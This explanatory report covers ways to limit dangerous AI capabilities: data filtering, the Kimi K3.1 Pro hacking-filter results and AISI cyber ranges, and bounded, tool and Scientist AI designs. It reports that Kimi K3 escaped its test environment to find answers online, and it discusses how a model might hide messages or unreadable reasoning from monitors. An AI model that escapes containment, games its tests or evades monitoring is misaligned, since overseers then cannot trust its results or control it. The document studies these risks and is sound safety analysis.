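According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when developers apply it to broad fields of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise reports lasting effects when researchers removed whole areas of science or engineering, but not when they removed toxic language, examples of compliance with harmful requests, or niche scientific topics.

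O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on specialised facts than on toxic language because the facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents. Toxic language requires no specialised knowledge, so a model that has learned ordinary words and how people argue can put together an insult that a filter removed.

A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it. In two earlier studies, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from one of these studies and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against retraining. Rathi and Radford's success with refusals is consistent with these findings, because their models had to recognise a whole unfamiliar subject. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so recognising it means judging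 how someone uses them.

Niche topics are hard to filter out of training data, probably because related documents contain much of the same information. If a developer removes papers on one virus but keeps the rest of virology, a model can still learn most of the relevant techniques from work on similar viruses. Removing all of virology would prevent this, but would also make the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

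*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful selection of training data as an effective way to limit knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. The experiments above support this for biology at small scale. None of them tried to remove hacking skills, which depend heavily on general programming ability.

Filtering is therefore more promising against misuse that requires specialised knowledge than against misalignment. The general skills that could lead to a loss of control, such as planning and persuasion, are hard to filter out, because a model can learn something about them from novels, history and business advice. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work, but they did not test this. Removing those papers might keep a model from learning the details of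 a particular safeguard, but the results on toxic language give little reason to expect it to remove the tendency to deceive.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he feared *Deep Ignorance* had presented filtering too favourably. The paper had reported that retraining a model or supplying it with documents could defeat filtering. But he thought it had focused on what filtering could do, when it should have stressed that filtering was not enough to make open-weight models safe.

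O'Brien particularly regretted arguing in one of the paper's footnotes that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could search without the model. He now thinks this argument was based too much on what chatbots could do in summer 2025. A year later, AI agents were running his experiments around the clock and helping him a great deal, even though he could write the code himself. An agent that lacks dangerous knowledge but can look it up might likewise do much of an attacker's work.

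As models improve in general, agents get better at finding and using information, which weakens the case for filtering training data. This is true even if every measurement in *Deep Ignorance* is correct, because those tests measured what a model knew.

O'Brien also worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, although he thinks developers of open-weight models have barely started to use it. Developers often don't report how much data they removed, though Moonshot AI has publicised its filtering of hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and lists filters for specific harms as future work.

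O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while and then fail as models become more capable. He wants developers to invest in methods that would stop an open-weight model from learning dangerous knowledge later, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem that scaling up current techniques is unlikely to solve.

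## Whether a dangerous skill can be separated from useful ones

The most successful filtering experiments removed medicine or the biology of dangerous pathogens, subjects that consist largely of facts. Hacking depends much more on programming and problem-solving, which developers want their models to have. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to weaken a strong model's hacking ability while keeping its programming ability. Compared with an unfiltered version, the model kept most of its hacking ability. This is the clearest test so far on a model near the frontier.

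### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with roughly three trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI made it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material scattered through the mid-training data (selected text used between pretraining and post-training) and to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises.

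Before publishing the model's parameters, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeded if, within three attempts, it wrote an exploit that could run any code on the target with the usual protections switched on.

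The version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained with it, solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

Allowing three attempts probably understates the effect of filtering, because a less reliable model can still succeed on its second or third try. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. Filtering would then have removed 28% of the improvement, which is a larger share than with three attempts but still leaves most of the gain.

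Moonshot's explanation is that general skill at coding and debugging carried over to security work. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The filtering began only after pretraining, so the released model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The filter may also have missed some material.

Another of Moonshot's results suggests that the explanation is incomplete. On the company's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro, while the exploit score more than doubled. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, and a small gain in reliability at each step can produce a large jump on a task where every step has to succeed. But K3 may also have contained a good deal of security knowledge that it couldn't use until the extra training made it better at long tasks. Testing a model whose training data was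 filtered from the start of pretraining would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The released model is still good at programming. Moonshot reports that it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A score for the unfiltered version would show how much the filter reduced programming ability, if at all.

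The exploit scores may overstate the absolute danger. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but did not gain full control in any of the Chrome tasks in the British and American evaluation mentioned earlier, so Moonshot's tasks are probably easier.

Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), not to eliminate hacking ability altogether. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that standard, the permitted level of hacking ability rises whenever other companies' models improve, and it depends on which competitors one counts. By Moonshot's measurements, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the filter moved K3.1 Pro from slightly above V4.1-Flash to slightly below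 it.

### The released model on simulated networks

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

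| Network | Starting point and defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
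| Zero Energy | A better-defended network with no planted way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Both models ran in the same agent software, with standard hacking tools and no internet connection. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but didn't need to alter K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks. A successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

With so few attempts, one extra success could easily be chance, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. They do support Moonshot's claim that the model trailed the best closed models by a few months, and they suggest a large improvement over K3. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on an older, less well-defended network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

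AISI had no unfiltered version to test, so its results show how much hacking ability remained in the released model but not how much the filter had removed. AISI also didn't separately test exploit development, the skill Moonshot had measured. Both Doing Life networks contained a planted route for the attacker to find, so a filter that made a model worse at writing new exploits might make little difference there. A real attack would be harder, because the networks had no human defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

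### Why skills are harder to withhold than facts

Someone writing an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program is storing in memory, guess where it will go wrong, write a test, interpret the failure and decide what to try next. Programmers do nearly all of this when they fix ordinary bugs. If a developer deleted every document about hacking from the training data, the model would still practise these skills throughout its training. It would lack only the techniques peculiar to attacks, such as ways to get around a particular memory protection. How well this filtering works depends on how hard those techniques are to rediscover.

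The history of language models fits this argument. When models were bad at logic and coding, they were also bad at hacking. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models eighteen months earlier routinely failed at basic steps such as checking a simple compiled program for memory errors. The correlation is weak evidence, since later models may also have seen more security material in training.

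An experiment by Surge AI gives more direct evidence that skills carry over between fields. Surge AI used reinforcement learning to train an existing model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and web research. None of the tasks involved coding, but the model's scores on software-engineering tests went up. Surge AI supplies training data, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The model could already program, so the office tasks may have taught it to plan and keep track of a long task without teaching it anything new about programming. But an attacker would also need those skills to carry out a 23-step intrusion.

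If the transfer works that way, removing security tasks from the training exercises can't prevent all of it. Moonshot's training covered hundreds of fields, and any of them might improve the general abilities that hacking uses.

### Anthropic's attempts to hold back hacking skills

Anthropic has also tried to keep a model's hacking ability below its general level. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, the company decided to restrict access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking skills. In the Opus 4.7 launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7.

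The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering and other general tasks, but only about as good at hacking. We would expect this result if Anthropic's experiments in selectively reducing hacking ability had worked. It could also have happened by chance, since a new model doesn't improve equally at everything. Only a comparison with a version trained without the experiments could show how much they contributed. Anthropic didn't rely on them, and released the model with safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. It also invited security professionals to apply for access.

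Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, offers stronger evidence that part of the skill can be held back. It was nearly equal to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but substantially worse at exploiting them, even though it matched or beat Mythos 5 on some general tests. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented this uneven result as deliberate. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking, but its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model was still better at hacking than the previous Opus 4.8. The company attributes the gain to general improvement, as it had earlier done for Sonnet 5, a weaker model.

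Finding a flaw resembles ordinary code review, while turning it into a working exploit takes more specialised technique, so it makes sense that general training would improve flaw-finding more than exploitation. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos 5 is a different model and probably a larger one. Still, together with Moonshot's 9.5-point drop, it suggests that specialised training adds hacking skill beyond what general ability provides. Developers who avoid such training can expect their model to be weaker at hacking than it would otherwise have been.

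A model that can find software flaws but can't write exploits is not harmless, because it greatly helps someone who already knows how to write them. Blocking that help would also take it away from the people who repair software. Anthropic has tried to separate the two groups by the material they supply. Opus 5's safeguards allow any user to search source code for flaws, which defenders often do, but block searches of compiled programs, which are more common in attacks. These safeguards restrict what users can request, but the model still has the underlying ability.

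### Why biology may be different

Facts matter more in biology than in hacking. Programming skill doesn't reveal how a particular virus behaves at a particular temperature, and a model can't find out by running a quick test on a computer. A biological experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks. In hacking, a model can learn much of what it lacks from the target program, because it can run an attack, see that it failed and try another within seconds. This helps to explain why the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which lacked specialised biological knowledge, stayed near chance on some tests of it, while Kimi K3.1 Pro remained a capable hacker. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also far weaker, however, and were trained on filtered data from the start.

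Anthropic's more serious risk category for biological and chemical weapons covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of either kind. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, but the company had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger and concluded that Opus 5 fell short of this category. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at both hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training.

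The contrast with hacking is a matter of degree. Two of Anthropic's tests for new weapons involve designing RNA sequences and predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble around their genetic material. Both require skill at modelling data as well as biological knowledge. A filter would probably do more to prevent someone from copying a known weapon, which depends on established protocols, than to stop a strong model from helping experts design a new one. Those experts would also supply much of the missing knowledge.

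### Whether a model could reconstruct what it never learned

The common objection that a sufficiently capable model could work out whatever its developers filtered out is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A model that has a program's code can in principle find a flaw in it by reasoning alone, because the flaw follows from the code. The date an obscure museum opened doesn't follow from anything else, so better reasoning won't recover it. Laboratory methods fall in between, since a model might infer the general approach from related work but still not know the details that make it succeed.

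Reasoning can take a model a long way in hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks, in every run they completed. AISI had given the network strong defences and planted no route through them, and a security review had found no known way in. The models found attacks that the network's designers had not intended, so they can't simply have recalled the answer. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt.

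This does not quite test the objection. The OpenAI models presumably learned about hacking in the usual way, and they combined known techniques to attack a new target. A model reconstructing a missing field would also have to invent the techniques. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a slightly better test because it had less security training than it might have had, but it still had K3's pretraining.

The filtered models that come closest to a real test were small. Rathi and Radford's largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned biology and other sciences but stayed near chance on medical exams, so its general knowledge did not let it recover the missing medicine. No one knows whether a model a thousand times larger would do better. A proper experiment would keep a subject out of every stage of a frontier model's training, deny the model any outside help and then test whether it could derive the missing knowledge.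 Filtering is cheap, but training a second frontier model for comparison is expensive, which is probably one reason the direct evidence comes from small models.

O'Brien fears that a capable agent could look up missing knowledge instead of having to reconstruct it. In August 2026, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from the isolated environment in which researchers were testing it and found the test answers online. The episode is not evidence about hidden knowledge of biology, but it shows that a model can use general computer skills to get information its testers meant to withhold. The objection that a model could reconstruct missing knowledge is therefore strongest where the model can search or run its own experiments, and weakest for unpublished laboratory details, which it can neither look up nor deduce.

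### Limiting only the ability to do AI research

Perhaps a limit could target the one ability that makes the others hardest to control. In a working note, Forethought names AI research, including machine-learning engineering and chip design, as the most worrying capability. According to the note, progress could become extremely fast once AI systems can do all of that work. Little time might then pass between systems that are easy to control and superintelligent ones that aren't, and a company or country with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage.

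Most earlier proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all training above a compute threshold. Forethought's version would give the project a monopoly only on training both above the threshold and aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build very capable systems for other purposes. Governments would subsidise the most helpful ones, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis or finding agreements that benefit both sides in a negotiation.

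Companies and countries would give up less under such a rule than under a general cap, so they might be more willing to accept it and have less reason to race. Enforcement would focus on the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. The project could audit their models at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. Forethought doubts that regulators need a precise list of forbidden abilities, since financial fraud is illegal even though no law can describe every form of it.

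The comparison with fraud is imperfect because fraud involves an intention to deceive, whereas a model can become good at AI research without anyone intending it. Most AI research consists of writing code, running experiments, finding out why they failed and analysing results, and companies in other industries pay for AI that does the same work. A rule against *aiming* to automate AI research could therefore miss a model whose developer wanted only a better programmer. Forethought describes two ways to apply its proposal. Under the first, companies would need permission for every training run above the threshold and would have to promise not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Under the second, they could train without permission, but it would be illegal to build a large model that meaningfully improved that automation. Forethought calls the first option more restrictive and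 the second riskier. The second would cover accidental cases because it applies to the finished model regardless of the developer's aim, but it might also forbid the best general programming models. One reader of Forethought's note asked how anyone could draw a clear line, and the results from existing models support that doubt.

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, even though it was much worse at exploiting software flaws. Opus 5's largest gains over the previous Opus model were in coding, using computers and long professional tasks. Avoiding offensive security training seems to have kept it behind in hacking, but its ability to do AI research rose with its general competence. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that AI research will be harder to separate from useful work than exploit development is.

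Developers may still be able to limit how well models direct research. Anthropic also judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. A model can be very useful for carrying out experiments and still be poor at choosing which questions to pursue or recognising which surprising results matter. Developers could avoid training models on those decisions, and leave recent AI papers and their own research records out of the training data. This might delay full automation, but it would do less to stop people from using the model to speed up their research, since they could choose the questions themselves and give it the coding.

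Forethought identifies two risks that could make its plan too difficult. A list of prohibited abilities might omit a dangerous one, and outsiders might restore a prohibited ability by training a permitted model further. The second risk is especially serious for AI research, because a strong programming model would already have most of the component skills and would need relatively little training to use machine-learning tools. If the model's parameters were public, the international project couldn't supervise that training, which might use far less compute than the threshold that brought the original model under the rules.

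## Building systems that lack autonomy, generality or memory

It is hard to keep an AI from learning to do AI research, because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming. Some researchers would therefore leave the useful skills in place and limit the system in other ways. They might build an AI that answers questions but can't act, one that is limited to a single subject, or one that keeps no memory between tasks. Narrow systems are already common, but designs that would keep most of the abilities of today's leading models are still mainly proposals.

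### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many subjects and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Their initials spell AGI. He would let developers build systems strong in one or two of these properties, but not all three.

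A personal assistant can be autonomous and general without having dangerous capabilities if it is not very intelligent. It might book flights, fill in forms and answer routine emails without asking permission each time. It would make mistakes, but it couldn't plan and carry out a major cyberattack. This protection disappears if someone replaces its model with a more capable one.

A self-driving car can be autonomous and highly skilled because it is narrow. It decides when to brake, but it can't write a program or negotiate a contract. It isn't entirely narrow, though. Aguirre notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably. For example, it needs to know that when a ball rolls into the road, a child may follow.

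A question-answering system can be intelligent and general if it is passive. It could explain how to build a vaccine factory, but people would have to decide to build one and do the work. People could also act on a dangerous answer, so passivity does little to prevent misuse. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an AI with expert knowledge of virology, even if it is narrow and passive.

Aguirre would use the law to deter developers from combining all three. A company that built such a system would be liable for any harm it caused, even without negligence, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The company could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. As a backstop, he proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, a thousand times the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty.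 He would also limit an AI's running speed to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

He concedes that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one far tends to raise the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The market has since moved towards the combination he wanted to avoid, and the strongest models now work as agents in many fields.

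### Narrow systems and collections of services

A narrow system lacks generality because its developer trains it on data for one task and scores it only on that task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-known example. It can't persuade people of anything because it handles proteins, not language. According to Aguirre, its training took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

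*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers can also distil a narrow system from a general one. The narrow system would inherit some of the general system's skill in one field without its knowledge of others. Someone would still have to build the general system and keep it secure. If the narrow system is an agent, its developer can also restrict its actions, so that a driving system, for example, controls only a car. Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents might still collude.

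One narrow system can't do most of what people want from general AI, but a large collection of them might. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such a collection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* summarises each service as producing a limited result for a particular task, using limited resources and time. An agent, by contrast, might pursue an open-ended goal indefinitely. To develop a drug, people might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and another to predict side effects, and each would stop when it had delivered its result.

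The collection could be general and highly capable even though no single service was. Aguirre favours a similar approach, in which the components exchange information that people can read. He expects this to need more engineering than training one enormous network, but thinks a compute cap would make the extra work worthwhile.

Commercial AI systems already combine several components, but they only partly resemble Drexler's proposal. Aguirre describes them as one main model that supplies most of the thinking, together with narrower models, tools and connecting software. The main model is general, so dividing up the work doesn't limit it. Even if every service were narrow, a program that chose the tasks and acted on the results could turn the collection into an agent, so the limits would have to cover that program too.

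### Bounded AI

Mateusz, who wrote the proposal at the research group Convergence Analysis, uses "bounded AI" to mean a system that is strong in the areas its job requires but too weak in others to prevent people from stopping it. The proposal assumes that some combination of abilities would provide many of the benefits of superintelligence without being enough to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz calls this the "Goldilocks Zone" and lists whether it exists as an open question.

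The proposal includes four examples.

| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities it must lack |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-research assistant | Understanding papers, searching for drugs, designing laboratory tests | Persuading people, copying itself to other computers |
| Computer assistant | General computer skills | Getting round security measures, copying itself |
| Software engineer | Writing and testing software | Improving itself, planting hidden flaws, copying itself |
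| Surgical planner | Planning operations within a surgeon's limits | Understanding its simulator well enough to cheat it |

The drug-research assistant is the most plausible. Its developer could leave politics and social life out of the training data, since chemistry doesn't depend on them. The software engineer is much harder to limit this way. A programmer who can find and repair a subtle flaw can usually plant one, and filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability. Mateusz recognises the difficulty and calls a field "high-risk" when its useful abilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones.

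Because nobody can be sure of a system's exact abilities, people must also be able to interrupt it. A developer would have to state how large the system's effects could be, both inside and outside its field, and how reliably people could stop them in each case. Less certain limits would require stronger means of stopping the system. This works only if the system is too weak to deceive or disable its monitors and people understand the field well enough to notice trouble early. Mateusz therefore rules out using bounded AI to automate alignment research as a whole, though it might help with parts that people can check.

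Mateusz cites OpenAI's o1, which answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, as evidence that abilities can be uneven. The proposal's example of an existing bounded system is AlphaFold, which is better evidence because its narrowness follows from how its developers trained it. The weaknesses of o1 were accidental, and later models are far more capable.

### Scientist AI

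The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is general and intelligent but has no goals. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. The only action of their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They compare it to an idealised scientist who wants only to understand.

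*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The first step is to rewrite the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and may also learn to imitate human motives. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as a record of what somebody said. If a company claims in a press release that a dam is safe, the training data would state that the company made this claim on a certain date. Only measurements, proofs, hypotheses and the results of computations would appear as plain statements about the world.

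The main component, the Predictor, learns to explain these records. The company may have issued the press release because the dam is safe, or because the company wants to avoid blame. The Predictor has to estimate the probability that the dam is safe, which may differ from the probability that people say so.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that could help with a question. The Predictor can then combine them using the law of total probability:

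P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the statement and z stands for each possible circumstance. Suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy rain, and a flood has a 50% chance with heavy rain and a 10% chance without it. The overall chance of a flood is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. Training would penalise the Predictor for inconsistent answers, such as 40% when someone asks about the flood directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that current frontier models receive no such training. Earlier studies found that language models break even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%.

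### Keeping goals out of the Predictor

The Scientist AI design avoids the usual training for assistants. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training a model to please users teaches it to choose answers for their effects, which can lead to flattery and to goals that nobody intended.

The Predictor's training would never reward an answer for what happens after someone reads it. Developers would fix the training data before each run, and they could not choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing their effects in the real world. If they later recorded those effects, they could add them only to the data for a new run. The Predictor could still learn to forecast the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answers, but training would not reward it for bringing about one outcome rather than another.

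Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem for this approach. If the Predictor announced that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail, but they might leave their money there if it announced that the bank would survive, so either forecast could prove right. Separate software would choose between such answers using rules that people could inspect. Alternatively, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The same software would also withhold any answer that the Predictor estimated would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

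Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000.

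We can infer little about a real system from that figure, because the system's mistakes would not be independent. A Predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery could make the same error 10,000 times. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice. Testers could disprove that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it.

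*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which matches what the system believes. Developers can reward correct answers but can't see an AI's beliefs directly, so an agent trained to give correct answers may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem. They argue that a Predictor with hidden aims would have to reveal them in its explanations or make coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. Their argument depends on the same unmeasured quantities.

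LawZero was still building Scientist AI in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which also reports that Bengio launched the organisation in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the system's main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026). The 2026 paper sets out requirements for rewriting the training data but does not give a finished method. There is no evidence yet that Scientist AI can be as reliable or useful as a leading model.

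### Removing memory between tasks

Goals are more dangerous in a system that can remember and pursue them for weeks. Scientist AI would therefore start afresh with every question. It could use working memory while processing a long question but would erase that memory afterwards, so the same question would always get the same answer.

Ordinary language models already lack memory between conversations. Using a model doesn't normally change its parameters, so in a new conversation it has only what it learned in training and what the prompt contains. Agent software adds memory by saving notes and including them in later prompts. A developer can therefore leave memory out of a model fairly easily, but will find it much harder to stop other people from adding it.

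A system without memory might also pick up clues about its situation from the question. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving any mention of the AI out of the question, or telling the system to assume that its answer will have no effect. Even with these precautions, a system with hidden aims could leave information in a document or program for a later copy to read. Because all copies have the same parameters, they might also follow the same strategy without communicating.

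### Making complex reasoning visible

The transformer design also limits how much a model can work out without writing anything down. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred in a large model. Each layer uses the results of the layer below, and the last one produces the next token. The model can also use its internal results from earlier tokens, but information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can send a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it as input.

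A layer can do an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in sequence when each step needs the result of the previous one. If a task needs thousands of such steps and has no shortcut, a model with a hundred layers can't complete it without writing down intermediate results, which a person or a monitoring program could read. A complicated plan to evade human control would probably have to appear in the text as well.

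A model might make a short harmful decision, such as giving a false answer, within its layers alone. Mateusz lists this as one way bounded AI could fail. The model might also hide messages in innocent-looking text, and enough reinforcement learning might make its reasoning no longer resemble human language. Developers would have to keep the written reasoning understandable and make sure someone checked it.

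Some newer designs remove the restriction. One feeds the network's final internal state back in as its next input, without converting it into a token. Another runs the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Researchers have built experimental models of both kinds, which can carry out long chains of reasoning that nobody can read.

These designs are attractive because words carry far less information than a model's internal state can hold. One token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits. A developer who insists on readable reasoning may therefore have to accept a slower or weaker model.

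### A design that cannot be scaled up

A limit written into software is easy to remove. For example, in a model that runs its layers repeatedly, the maximum number of repetitions may be a single number in the program. The online post *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* therefore proposes finding a type of AI that can't exceed a certain level of intelligence, however much computing power its developers use, so there would be no software limit to remove.

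Such a design could keep learning new facts and specific skills but would not get better at combining them. To attract companies, it would have to be cheaper than today's neural networks at the permitted level. The post mentions older statistical methods as a partial precedent, since they often work better than neural networks on small problems but can't learn patterns as complex. It suggests building a chatbot from decision trees, which sort data through a series of simple questions, to see where its progress stops.

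No suitable design is known. Some months later, the author doubted the suggested route in a comment on the post, because language models probably already learn quite efficiently from their training data. That would leave little room for a cheaper alternative. Even if someone found one, regulators would still have to stop people from running ordinary neural networks instead.

### How tools become agents

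In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could be a tool, like Google Maps. In the passage that Mateusz quotes, Karnofsky describes a tool as a program that works out which action would best achieve some aim and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent takes the action itself. He thought that programmers could separate working out the action from taking it, and leave out the second step.

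The separation also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, because a programmer only has to replace the instruction to display an action with one to carry it out. Critics including the writer Gwern Branwen objected that people would do this because agents are more useful. Mateusz groups the objections to tool AI into three kinds. The first is that people have an incentive to give their tools more freedom. The second is that the boundary between advice and action is vague enough for them to do so while claiming to follow the rules. The third is that an intelligent system with a goal may try to become more like an agent, because acting helps it achieve the goal.

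Scientist AI's training is meant to deal with the last problem by giving the system no goal, but it can't stop a user from supplying one. The user could ask the Predictor what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some aim, have a program carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The Predictor would still have no goals or memory, but the loop would have both, as well as a way to act. Bengio and colleagues described this possibility in 2025, and the 2026 paper says its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agent.

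Scientist AI's designers propose using another copy of it to check each of an agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. The checking system would have to be at least as capable as the agent it supervised. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. A company that runs the Predictor on its own computers could require the check, but anyone with a copy of the parameters could leave it out. The design therefore offers more protection against a system that develops goals by accident than against people who deliberately build an agent.

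Bengio and colleagues also argue that people need agents less than they think. A Scientist AI could propose the experiments most likely to settle a scientific question, and human researchers could carry them out. Aguirre expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, since there are already millions of skilled people to use them. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer. Mateusz would instead allow agents but confine them to narrow fields, which would meet some of the demand.

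The commercial pressure to build agents depends on how well they work. Aguirre points out that someone who is 97% reliable at each step will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. An agent with that record needs a person to check its work, so it saves less labour than it seems to. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 98% of the time, and the person would mostly slow it down. In 2026 doubts about reliability and security were still holding back the use of agents, which left room for more passive tools. But developers had sharply increased their releases of agents in 2025 and were giving them more autonomy. As agents become more reliable, a developer who sells only tools will give up more, especially if competitors sell agents.

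## Whether a limited system is safe without being aligned

If a developer builds a system without dangerous capabilities, then under the argument for replacing alignment, nobody needs to know the system's goals. Whether that is right depends on three of the argument's premises: that catastrophe requires particular capabilities, that someone can verify the system lacks them, and that the system is still worth having.

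### Why goals might not matter

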